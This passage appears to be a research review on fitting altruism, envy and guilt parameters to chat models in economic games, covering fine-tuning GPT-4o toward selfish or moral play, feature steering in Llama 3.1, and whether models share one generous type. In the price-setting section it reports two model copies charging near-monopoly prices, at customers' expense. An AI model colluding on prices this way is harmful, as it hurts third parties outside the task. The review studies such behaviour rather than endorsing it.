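*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) sorted 174 Swiss students into three types by their allocation choices. Strong altruists would pay 86 cents (a weight of about 0.46) to give a dollar to someone who had less than they did, and moderate altruists would pay 15 cents (a weight of about 0.13).

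The third type disliked being behind and otherwise behaved selfishly. The researchers report that this type would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone who was ahead, but the published envy parameter of 0.437 implies about 30 cents.

The weights fitted to the models on the battery resemble those of a strong altruist who has more than the other person. When they have less, even the strong altruists put far less weight on the other person. A model with a w of 0.5 and no concern about gaps in payoff would still pay a dollar to give a richer partner a dollar.

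The same students then decided whether to return trust in ten trust games, and whether to reward or punish another player in two further games. Bruhin and colleagues predicted these decisions much better with the three types than with demographic and personality measures alone. Separate estimates for each person predicted them only slightly better than the types did. The main error was the prediction that students who disliked being behind would never return trust, when in fact they did so if the cost was moderate.

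Blanco and colleagues had less success. Participants' guilt was only weakly related to their ultimatum offers, and the parameters predicted play unevenly in two further games. In the public goods game, each pound contributed cost the contributor 30 pence and gave the other player 70. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player moved first. If that player cooperated, the second could also cooperate, for £14 each, or defect, taking £17 and leaving the first player £7. In both games, a player with a guilt parameter below 0.3 should keep the money when ahead.

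| Decision | Predicted number | Actual number | Among those predicted to do it | Among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute nothing to the public good | at least 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Defect after the other player cooperated | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |

*Predictions from fitted envy and guilt for 61 people, calculated from the results of Blanco and colleagues.*

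For contributions and first moves, the predicted totals were roughly right, but the parameters hardly helped to predict what each person would do. For second moves, the parameters did help to predict individual behaviour, since people with low guilt defected more often, but far more people defected than predicted. The researchers suggest that one parameter can reflect several motives, such as fairness in one game and reciprocity in another, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. If so, fitted weights should predict play best across games that involve the same motives, which would also explain why the chat models' weights transferred better between cooperation games than from the battery.

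*Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time* (Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2019) reports more favourable results. A large and varied Danish sample took the Equality Equivalence Test and played a trust game and a public goods game. People's preferences in the test predicted their play better than any of 21 other characteristics, even though the experiments were spread over more than a year. Unlike Blanco and colleagues, Hedegaard and colleagues also asked people what they expected others to contribute. Giving in an ordinary dictator game did not predict behaviour well.

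*The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) found three stable preference types in four data sets. These types predicted new choices as well as a model with separate parameters for each person, and substantially better than a single set of average parameters.

The Equality Equivalence Test and the Bruhin choices, both part of the battery, have predicted how people play other games, though not reliably for every person or game. The prediction errors seem more systematic for the chat models. All three models were more selfish than predicted in all three games, whereas the prediction errors for people in Blanco and colleagues' experiment partly cancelled out across the group.

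### Matching the first round but not the last

A model's behaviour can also change within a single game. Bin Tareaf had groups of agents play repeated games, with each group running a single model, and compared their average behaviour with published human results. The twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the findings may not apply to larger models.

In the public goods game, four agents received 20 points in each of ten rounds. People typically begin by contributing about half their points and end at about 15 percent. Eight of the eleven models with enough data came within ten percentage points of the human average in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three didn't change, and only Qwen3-32B declined, from 15 percent to nothing.

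The match in the first round is weak evidence of human-like preferences, because a model that answers "half" to any question about dividing money would match too. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in the first round of every run, and still contributed half in the tenth. Human groups have a similar average but include both free riders and people who contribute everything.

A fixed w doesn't explain the human decline either, because the payoffs are the same in each round. People's contributions fall partly because many people cooperate only as long as others do. Contributions from a simple program that follows this rule fell from 48 to 7 percent, much closer to the human pattern than those of any of the models. Estimates of w from a single round leave out this response to other players.

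The option to punish others usually raises contributions in human groups. In four of the nine models with enough data, it significantly lowered final contributions, by up to 53 percent of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

In the ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf tested whether a responder's acceptance threshold, the basis for estimating envy, would adjust to new payoffs. He presented fixed offers from a pot of 100 points and, in one version, gave the responder 40 points for rejecting. A responder trying only to maximize its points should reject anything below 40 in that version. R1-Distill, the only model trained specifically for reasoning, did almost exactly that. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when rejecting would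 have earned it 40.

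## Changing the estimates by retraining and by internal steering

The estimates so far describe chat models as their developers released them. Two studies changed a model and measured how it played. One retrained GPT-4o on answers calculated from a selfish or a moral utility function, and the other altered Llama 3.1's internal calculations while it answered.

Both interventions changed how generously the models played. Retraining lowered GPT-4o's guilt parameter from 0.61 to 0.22 in the selfish version and 0.44 in the moral one. Both values stayed above zero, although the training answers assumed no guilt. Neither study shows where the generous default came from, and nobody appears to have estimated these parameters for the same model before and after its training as a chat assistant.

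### GPT-4o and 112 people

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave GPT-4o three games that Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger had run with 112 people:

- **Sequential prisoner's dilemma:** the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.
- **Trust game:** the first player decides whether to invest, and the second either shares the proceeds equally or keeps most of them.
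- **Ultimatum game:** the proposer chooses between 50 points each and one unequal split, from 60/40 to 85/15. A rejection leaves both players with 10.

Each game had six versions with different payoffs, and GPT-4o played each version in 50 separate conversations. It chose a move for each role and estimated what other players would do. In a revised version of the paper, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) also report results for o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason before answering.

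| Decision | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as first player | 30 | 97 | 1 |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 31 | 98 | 1 |
| Cooperate after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Invest | 44 | 97 | 0 |
| Share the proceeds | 33 | 95 | 0 |
| Offer an equal split | 51 | 96 | 2 |
| Accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 100 |

*Percentage of choices, averaged over the six versions of each game, from Lu and colleagues.*

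The second player's choices put bounds on guilt. After the first player cooperates, the second can cooperate too, for R points each, or defect, taking T and leaving the other player S. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, cooperating is better if

β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S)

This cut-off ranges from 0.08 to 0.56 across the six prisoner's dilemmas. Half of the people cooperated at the lowest cut-off and 15 percent at the highest. GPT-4o cooperated 90 percent of the time at the highest cut-off and at least 98 percent of the time at the others, which suggests a guilt parameter of 0.56 or more. The same reasoning puts o3-mini's guilt parameter below about 0.1. o3-mini also accepted 15 points when the proposer took 85, so its envy parameter was at most about 0.07.

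To estimate the parameters for GPT-4o, Lu and colleagues added a term for Kantian morality to the Fehr-Schmidt function. They kept the envy and guilt penalties but replaced the player's own payoff with a mix that gives a weight κ to what the player would get if the other player followed the same strategy:

(1 − κ)·(expected payoff) + κ·(payoff if both use this strategy)

GPT-4o's estimated guilt was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. Its estimated envy was 0.04, compared with 0.16, and its Kantian weight was 0.05, compared with 0.10. The human guilt estimate is close to the mean of 0.214 that Fehr and Charness cite for strategic games, but the human envy estimate is far below the 0.727 they cite.

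The researchers conclude that GPT-4o hardly responds to incentives, because it cooperated at almost every set of payoffs. But a second player with a guilt of 0.61 would also cooperate in all six prisoner's dilemmas. To tell strong guilt from a fixed habit of cooperating, the researchers would need payoffs at which a second player cooperates only if their guilt is well above 0.61.

The envy estimate depends on the wording of the prompt. Lu and colleagues adapted the original instructions for the model. With the exact instructions that people had received, GPT-4o cooperated after a defection in 95 percent of answers, compared with 2 percent under the adapted ones. A Fehr-Schmidt player would do this in all six versions only if the envy parameter α were −0.25 or lower, which means valuing the payoff of someone who is ahead. Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as qualitatively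 similar, but the sign of α would probably change.

### Retraining on 400 worked examples

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes its internal weights. Lu and colleagues made two fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, each with 400 examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. They prepared the examples as follows:

1. They drew random payoffs between 0 and 100 that formed a prisoner's dilemma.
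2. They assumed that other players cooperate as often as the 112 people did.
3. They calculated the best strategy for a purely selfish player, or for a moral player with κ = 0.5 and no envy or guilt.
4. They wrote out the calculation and the resulting choice as the answer for the model to learn.

For four fifths of the examples, they kept only payoffs where the target player would choose differently from an altruist or an inequity-averse player.

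In one example with a selfish player, both players get 81 points if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. The selfish player always defects when it moves second. When it moves first, it expects 28 percent of people to cooperate if it cooperates and 11 percent to cooperate if it defects. It would then average 47.2 points by cooperating and 43.7 by defecting, so even a selfish player cooperates when it moves first.

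| Player | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (κ) | Noise (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| Selfish version | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4.53 |
| Selfish target | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Moral version | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| Moral target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | – |

*Estimates before and after fine-tuning, from Lu and colleagues. The targets are the values behind the training examples.*

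The moral version came fairly close to its target for κ but kept most of GPT-4o's guilt. The selfish version ended up with about as much guilt as people, but its choices were not much like theirs. It never cooperated as second player in the prisoner's dilemma, which implies a guilt parameter near zero. In the trust game, it shared the proceeds 55 percent of the time. It also shared more often when keeping them would have earned it 90 points than when it would have earned 80, which no fixed guilt parameter can explain. The fitted value of 0.22 averages over its behavior in the two games.

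Its envy estimate has the same problem. The selfish version rejected every 85/15 split, although accepting would have earned it 5 points more. Rejecting those splits requires an α above 0.07, but the estimate is slightly negative. The selfish version also always cooperated as first player, while a selfish player with the beliefs used in training would do so in only one of the six versions of the game. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many examples where cooperating first was the best choice.

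The moral version did apply the Kantian rule to some new payoffs. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 45, but if one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10, an average of 50. Since the roles are random, players would earn more on average if everyone followed a strategy that produces the unequal outcome. After the other player cooperated, the moral version cooperated 32 percent of the time in this game, compared with 100 percent in the other five. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a Kantian player with no envy should accept every offer, but the moral version accepted only 2 percent of the 85/15 splits.

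Retraining changed some choices that a simple instruction did not. When Lu and colleagues told the original GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, it still returned cooperation in almost every answer. Abels and colleagues had more success changing other models' choices with persona prompts.

### Self-driving cars and price-setting

Lu and colleagues then tested the retrained versions on two unrelated tasks. In the first, they asked the model to imagine riding in a self-driving car with a relative or a coworker and to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it would be to buy different cars. The selfish version rated a car that saves the most lives at 20 with a relative on board and 87.5 with a coworker. The moral version rated it about 66 in both cases.

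The researchers interpret the selfish version's ratings as self-interest that responds to the situation. But that version gave almost no support to a car that always protects its passengers, with ratings of 0 and 1, even though a self-interested buyer who will ride in the car should prefer it.

In the second task, two copies of a model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, GPT-4o charged 1.84 on average, the selfish version 1.73 and the moral version 1.64.

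GPT-4o's high price is consistent with concern for the other player, because a firm that valued its rival's profit as much as its own would aim for the monopoly price. The customers who pay the high price are not players in the game. The moral version's low price is harder to explain. Its training function scores a price by what the firm would earn if both firms charged it. That score is highest at the monopoly price, so the moral version should have charged more than the selfish version.

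### Finding features linked to giving

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations instead of its weights. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, in a $100 dictator game. With a neutral prompt, it gave away 46.4 percent on average. Calling it "a generous decision maker" raised this to 49.1 percent, and calling it "a selfish decision maker" lowered it to 22.1 percent.

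To examine the difference, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many simpler patterns called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable ideas. The researchers selected features in four steps:

1. They recorded the activations at the end of two prompts that were identical except for the words "generous" and "selfish".
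2. They measured how closely each feature lined up with the difference between the two recordings.
3. They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts that used other sums or synonyms, and kept the features that ranked highly in all nine pairs and always pointed the same way.
4. They took the 2,048 features with the strongest average link, about 0.02 percent of the total.

They then checked which of these features were active on other tasks. One group of 327 was relatively more active on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, and another group of 328 was relatively more active on problems that need several steps of reasoning.

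### Changing the features

In the first intervention, Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but replaced the activations of selected features with those from the selfish prompt. Changing the reasoning group lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Giving fell by only 1.0 point when they changed the quick-judgment group, and by 0.6 points when they changed a random set of the remaining features.

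In the second, they combined both groups into a single direction and added it to the model's activations under the neutral prompt. Pushing towards generosity moved gifts towards an equal split, and pushing towards selfishness moved them towards zero. The same direction also changed behaviour in games that had not been used in the selection. As the investor in a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4 percent of its money, compared with 43.2 percent when pushed towards generosity and 2.8 percent when pushed towards selfishness. Public-good contributions, ultimatum offers and gifts at other prices of giving moved the same way.

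The 16.4 percent also shows that the model's unaltered generosity carries over poorly between games. Because the amount sent triples, an investor who valued both payoffs equally would send everything. An equal split in the dictator game implies a guilt of at least 0.5, and an investor with that much guilt who only disliked being ahead would still send $25 to equalise the payoffs.

Steering the model toward generosity raised the lowest offer it would accept as the responder in the ultimatum game. An altruistic responder would accept lower offers, which suggests that the steering direction represents something other than altruism. A preference for equal splits would explain both the higher minimum and the larger gifts.

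A tendency to answer "50" instead of "0" would do the same. Some of the selected features directly promote those numbers as the next word, and the researchers listed "0" as a sign of self-interest and "50" as a sign of fairness. They found that steering had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles, but the correct answers were 1, 5 and 7, so the puzzles are a weak test of this explanation.

This direction, like Cook and colleagues' control vectors, may work much as an instruction does. Zhang and colleagues did not fit a utility function, so the direction's effect on w or guilt is unknown.

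### Where does the generous default come from?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they teach it to act as an assistant, usually by having it imitate example answers and then rewarding preferred ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters decide which answers are preferred. Researchers often attribute chat models' generosity to RLHF, since raters may favor fair and considerate answers.

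*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's behaviour in ultimatum bargaining to RLHF because the behaviour barely changed when the researchers reworded the prompts. The wording is therefore an unlikely cause, but the behaviour could still come from the base model's training text. Lu and colleagues say more cautiously that OpenAI's earlier training likely built in some default tendencies.

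The two main studies are compatible with this explanation but don't test it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can change the fitted parameters, so post-training could have set them originally. The features in Llama can change its gifts, but Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the base model already had them. Post-training doesn't always make a model generous, since o3-mini was also post-trained and played almost entirely selfishly.

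Two studies compare base models with their post-trained versions. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of open-weight models by having copies of the same model play each other for 200 rounds. In one game, each player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. When players could see the last 40 rounds, base models cooperated 53 to 54 percent of the time, models trained on example answers 13 to 16 percent, and fully post-trained models 9 to 12 percent.

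The base models may have chosen almost at random, so this result may not contradict the usual explanation, as it seems to. They had two options and cooperated near 50 percent of the time, and that rate barely changed as the benefit fell from 2.4 times the cost to 1.1 times. Repeated play also lets one defection set off others, which can't happen in a dictator game. When Liu and colleagues asked for single decisions, the last stage of post-training raised contributions to a public good by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with training on example answers alone, but lowered cooperation in the paying game by about 2 points.

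*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well base and post-trained models predicted people's choices, using 120 pairs of models. Base models did better in 213 of 235 comparisons on games with several rounds, while post-trained models did better in 57 of 71 on one-shot games. The researchers conclude that post-training shifts models from what people do towards what they approve of. They scored predictions by correlation, which ignores the average level, so a model that overestimated everyone's generosity by the same amount would not score lower.

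Neither comparison measures how much a model gives away or estimates w, guilt or envy, so the common claim that alignment training makes models generous remains an inference. Researchers could test it by giving a budget-set task to the public base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They would need to design the prompt carefully, because when Shapira and colleagues removed the structured answer format from theirs, the probability that base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent.

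## Do the estimates collapse onto one generous type?

Many of the fitted numbers for chat models look alike. The weight on the other's payoff (w) is often near 0.5, guilt is often above 0.5, and a model's repeated answers barely differ. It is tempting to conclude that the models have collapsed onto one generous type while people are spread over many. But "collapse" can mean any of three things:

- One model's repeated answers vary less than a population's answers.
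- Different models have much the same preferences.
- A model that plays many different people gives much the same answer for all of them.

A model's repeated answers usually vary less than people's answers, but this is little evidence of what its preferences are. Most models agree on how to split a fixed pot but disagree about much else. When models are given personas that describe only a person's background, their answers miss most of the variety among people. Personas that state a person's traits can restore much of it.

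### Why 30 runs are not 30 people

A crowd's answers vary for two reasons. People differ from each other in lasting ways, and each person also answers a little differently from one occasion to the next. If the two are unrelated, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

total variance = variance between people + variance within a person

Suppose each person in half of a population gives away $10 out of $100 on average, each person in the other half gives $40 on average, and each person's gifts vary around their own average with a standard deviation of $8. The personal averages have a standard deviation of $15. The total variance is 225 + 64 = 289, so the population's gifts have a standard deviation of $17.

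If a researcher asks one of the $40 givers 30 times, the answers will average about $40, with a standard deviation of $8. A researcher who mistook them for answers from 30 people would report that the population gives $40 on average, plus or minus about $3, when it gives $25. Asking the same person 3,000 times would shrink the margin of error but leave the estimate at about $40.

Repeated runs of a model with the same prompt are comparable to that one person's answers. A model with a standard deviation of $8 would vary less than the crowd but exactly as much as each person in it. If its standard deviation were $17, it would match the crowd's spread but vary twice as much as any one person. Llama 3.1 8B may be an example, since its answers varied almost as much as people's in the games that Wang and colleagues ran. Raising the temperature increases only the variance within the model.

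Mei called ChatGPT's preferences "much narrower than the human distribution" in *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2024), an interview about the classroom study. Mei and colleagues were more careful in the paper itself, warning that one person might vary just as little. To check this, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question many times.

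The same issue arises with other fitted parameters. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) estimated a risk preference for 100 agents running Llama 3.3 70B without personas, and for people who did the same foraging task. The spread across the agents was about half the human spread. Since all 100 agents were the same model, their spread must come from chance in the answers or in the trials, while the human spread also includes lasting differences between people.

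Identical agents also make it hard to test whether a parameter is related to behaviour. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found that people's fitted learning parameters were related to their behaviour in the expected ways. These relationships were weaker and only partial among the language-model agents, and the researchers cite the agents' similar parameter estimates as a problem. Likewise, comparing runs that all have the same w cannot show whether a higher w goes with more generous play.

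### Do different models agree?

This question calls for one estimate per model. The next table collects the estimates for models without an assigned character.

| Study | Model | Task | Estimate | People | Pattern the choices fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | GPT-4 | Dictator game | w = 0.50 | 0.34 | Equal split |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Budget sets | w = 0.49 | 0.27 | Larger total, or points split in proportion to the exchange rates |
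| Horton | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | Charness-Rabin games | w above 0.2 | 0.21 | Largest total |
| Manning and Horton | GPT-4o | Charness-Rabin games | ρ at least 0.5 | 0.42 | Largest total, with ties going to equality |
| Ross and colleagues | Six models from 2023 and 2024 | Ultimatum offers | 46 to 62% offered | 40% | Equal split or more, or fear of rejection |
| Corazzini and colleagues | Gemma-7B | Ultimatum game | envy = 0.45 | 0.47 | Equal split, or fear of rejection |
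| Cook and colleagues | Eight open-weight models | Dictator game | guilt above 0.5 | 0.33 | Equal split |
| Cook and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Dictator game | guilt at most 0.5 | 0.33 | Selfish |
| Polachek and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Dictator game | guilt at most 0.5 | 0.33 | Selfish |
| Araujo and Uhlig | GPT-5 mini | Ultimatum game | envy near 0 | 0.73 | Selfish |
| Araujo and Uhlig | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | Ultimatum offers | 62 to 68% offered | 40% | More than half to the other |
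| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Three two-player games | guilt = 0.61 | 0.24 | Equal split |
| Lu and colleagues | o3-mini | Three two-player games | guilt below 0.1 | 0.24 | Selfish |
| Abels and colleagues | Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer, Qwen 3.8 | Preference tests | w near 0.5 | – | Largest total |
| Abels and colleagues | The same three | Cooperation games | w near 0 | – | Selfish |

*Estimates, and bounds implied by the choices. The human values come from the same study or from the human experiments and meta-analyses described earlier.*

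The models do not share one type. Several are close to selfish, as are 5 to 33 percent of people in the broad human samples. Others resemble people who care about equality or about the total payoff. The models rarely resemble the many people who give a little. None looks spiteful, whereas 8 to 14 percent of people did in the broad samples that took Kerschbamer's test. Some models offer more than half, which people hardly ever do.

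Counting the rows would not show how common each type is among models in general, because researchers chose these models for convenience, several come from the same company, and they learned from much of the same text.

The models that look generous may also have different preferences. Dodivers and Rafai (2025) repeated an earlier dictator experiment on ChatGPT but multiplied the gifts, to separate inequality aversion, altruism and a tendency to pick an obvious number such as half. When the recipient gets one dollar for each dollar given, all three can lead to an even split. When the recipient gets three, a player who always answers "half" still gives half, one who wants equal payoffs gives less, and one who wants the largest total gives everything.

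The ultimatum offers that Polachek and colleagues collected also differ widely. The researchers told the models, as participants in the original human experiment were told, that a proposer who expects any positive offer to be accepted should offer the minimum. The villagers in India offered 19 percent on average, while Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2 percent and GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent. Offers also varied between models from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 38 percent, far more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered 37 percent, compared with 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. These offers partly reflect what the models expected responders to accept, but they are hard to reconcile with a shared default.

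### The same median, but different stability

The dictator game with a fixed pot gives the most uniform results. Einwiller and colleagues tried eight system prompts on their eight models: an empty one, three short ones, and four long ones from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots. Most models' typical answer was an even split under every prompt, even when they were dividing liters of water or kilograms of rice.

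The Grok and DeepSeek prompts each made several models more generous, while the Claude prompt made little difference to any model. The researchers describe Llama 3 70B both as a model that shifted and as one that did not.

The researchers worded the question in ten ways, so the spread in this study includes differences between wordings as well as chance. A user who rephrased a request would notice those differences with Gemini or Grok 3 Mini, but hardly with Claude 3 Haiku or DeepSeek-V3, although the typical answers were often the same. Some of the differences may also be errors made when each model converted its own free-text answers into numbers.

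### Taking away the middle option

In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), with selfish, balanced and altruistic options, every model chose the balanced one every time. The main study offered no compromise, and 24 models each answered 17 two-option questions three times. The questions included whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all, whether to relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbor move, and whether to split $10 anonymously as $10 and nothing or as $5 each.

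The share of altruistic choices ranged from 47.9 percent for Mistral Nemo to 85.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a mean of 65.6 percent. So models that look identical when a compromise is available can differ when there isn't one.

Chance could account for much of that range. Suppose every model had the same 65.6 percent probability of choosing the altruistic option in every scenario. The standard deviation across models would be about 7 percentage points if the three repeats were independent, and about 12 if they were identical. The actual figure was 8.8. Andric used a temperature of 0.1, so the repeats were probably nearly identical. Some scenarios must have drawn more altruistic answers than others, which would reduce the spread expected from chance, but 17 scenarios are too few to rank the models reliably.

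The score also combines choices in which a single motive would lead to opposite behavior. A Fehr-Schmidt player with a guilt of 0.6 would split the $10 evenly but keep the $100, because donating all of it creates an equally large gap in the other direction. The score counts the first choice as altruistic and the second as selfish. A model with a score near 50 percent might therefore have a consistent dislike of inequality.

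Andric also tested whether the models' word associations predict their choices. The models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest. All 24 models linked the positive words with concern for others, but the strength of this link did not significantly predict altruistic choices. The correlation was 0.22 (95 percent interval −0.19 to 0.57), so a moderate relationship is still possible. About two fifths of the models scored above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1 for the strength of the link, which left little variation to compare with their choices.

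The models also rated their own altruism at 77.5 percent of the scale, well above their share of altruistic choices. But the prompts asked them to advise a friend, and a model might recommend less generosity to a friend than it would show in its own choices.

### Current models

Researchers have published choices made by the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but apparently no fitted values for w, guilt or envy. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all far from the human distribution, and Saxena and colleagues found the same for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. These distances don't show whether the models are one type, because two models can be equally far from people in different directions.

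*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had people and models play a simulated race to develop AI. People's rates of unsafe choices covered nearly the whole possible range, while each model stayed within a fairly narrow band. The researchers sorted each run into one of four patterns found among people. GPT-5-nano's play was cautious from the start in 99.2 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 5's in 66.7 percent. Gemini 3 Flash started cautiously in only 1.7 percent and aggressively in 78.3 percent. The game has no w to estimate, but it shows that current models can differ from one another even when each varies little from run to run.

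### Playing 70,000 survey respondents

A single model might still reproduce the variety among people if it plays a different person each time. *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Global Preference Survey, which measured altruism, trust and four other preferences in about 80,000 people from 76 countries. The altruism score combines how willing people say they are to give to good causes, on a scale from 0 to 10, with how much of an unexpected windfall they say they would donate.

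*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* repeated the survey with personas based on about 70,000 of the real respondents. Each prompt gave one person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive ability, usually in the language of the original interview. The researchers collected eight sets of answers from GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, the newest being Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the eight sets came from running GPT-4o mini a second time with English prompts.

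Within countries, the models' predictions of altruism were positively correlated with actual altruism in 92.5 percent of cases, but the relationship was weak. A one-unit rise in predicted altruism went with a rise of only 0.075 units in actual altruism, or 0.034 after controlling for gender, age and cognitive ability. These figures measure differences between people, so the simulated people could still be more or less generous on average than the real ones.

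On average, a model simulating a country's respondents produced about a tenth as many different altruism scores as the real respondents did. DeepSeek-V3 gave every simulated person in Botswana the same score. This average somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the survey fills in missing answers with estimates, which adds distinct values to the human data. Trust avoids this problem because it depends on a single question, and the models produced about a quarter as many different trust answers as people did.

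Giving everyone the exact average for their demographic group would not have reproduced the human spread. If age, gender, region and ability explained 4 percent of the variance in altruism, the standard deviation of those averages would be only 20 percent of the human one, since the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. The other 96 percent of the variance would lie between people whom the prompt describes identically. A model could add random variation to match the total, but it could not predict which of these people were more generous.

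The models also got some of the group differences wrong. Women in the survey scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on altruism than comparable men. The simulated gap was larger in seven of the eight sets and reached 0.45 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of this exaggeration may arise because the gap is measured in standard deviations, and the models' scores varied less than people's. Altruism was not significantly related to age among real respondents, but it was in all eight simulated sets.

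Differences between countries were even harder to reproduce. People's altruism tends to be higher in countries with stronger family ties, and six of the eight sets showed this. It is also lower where land is better suited to agriculture, but only one set reproduced this. Across all the survey's preferences, GPT-4o reproduced the most published country-level findings, 13 of 35, while GPT-4o mini in local languages reproduced one.

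### Personas that state a person's traits

Ma (2024) also found that giving models a human-like identity did not make them behave like people in dictator games. How well they matched people depended on the model and the prompt, with no clear pattern. Cook and colleagues' fictional American personas made little difference to most models' offers either. But prompts that directly describe how someone makes decisions have much larger effects.

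Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, compared GPT-4.1's choices with those of 78,657 MobLab players. Without a prompt describing a character, GPT-4.1 generally concentrated its choices on one or two values in each game. Its choices closely matched the human distribution in most games when it was prompted with a mixture of characters, each rated from 1 to 5 on up to five traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust.

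The researchers chose the mixture separately for each game to fit the human data. The close match therefore shows that GPT-4.1 can produce many kinds of behaviour, but not that it can predict how common each kind is. A harder test required one character to match one person's choices in at least five roles, to within an average of 10 percent of the possible range. GPT-4.1 without a character matched only 30 of 1,734 people. Characters with one to five traits matched another 1,256, and 448 people had no match.

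The characters also helped to predict choices left out of the fit. The researchers chose a character for each person based on that person's other games, then used it to predict the remaining one. The average error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the same game. Using a random person's choice as the guess gave an error 1.43 times that of the model, so the characters captured something lasting about individuals. The 1.11 figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the number of traits that worked best for each game.

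The best three traits across all ten roles were risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, not altruism. Fairness, however, was the best single trait for dictators and ultimatum responders. Jackson and colleagues caution that a good fit does not show that the prompted traits are people's real motives. They found similar trait effects in GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so newer models can also play a range of characters.

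### The case for collapse and the case against it

The evidence for collapse comes from the models' default behaviour. Models from many companies usually split a fixed pot evenly, and every model in Andric's pilot chose the compromise every time. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* found a similar tendency outside money games, with fitted utility functions that clustered around neutral ethical positions. In the virtual survey, the models also made similar errors, and their estimates of how preferences differ by gender, age and ability had an average correlation of 0.815 with each other. Averaging several models would therefore keep many of their shared mistakes and still miss most of the people who give nothing or only a little.

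However, models with very different preferences can all choose an even split. When researchers changed the price, the role or the opponent, the models gave very different answers. Even in simple games, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 are clear exceptions to the generous default. Training a model to reason may explain some of these exceptions, but Microsoft's two Phi 4 reasoning models still gave away 30 to 47 percent.

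The results from Abels and colleagues are the strongest evidence against a single generous type. The three models they tested agreed with each other in each setting, but their weights were equal in the preference tests and selfish in the cooperation games. The evidence supports the narrower claim that most chat models give about half when the prompt is neutral and the pot is fixed.
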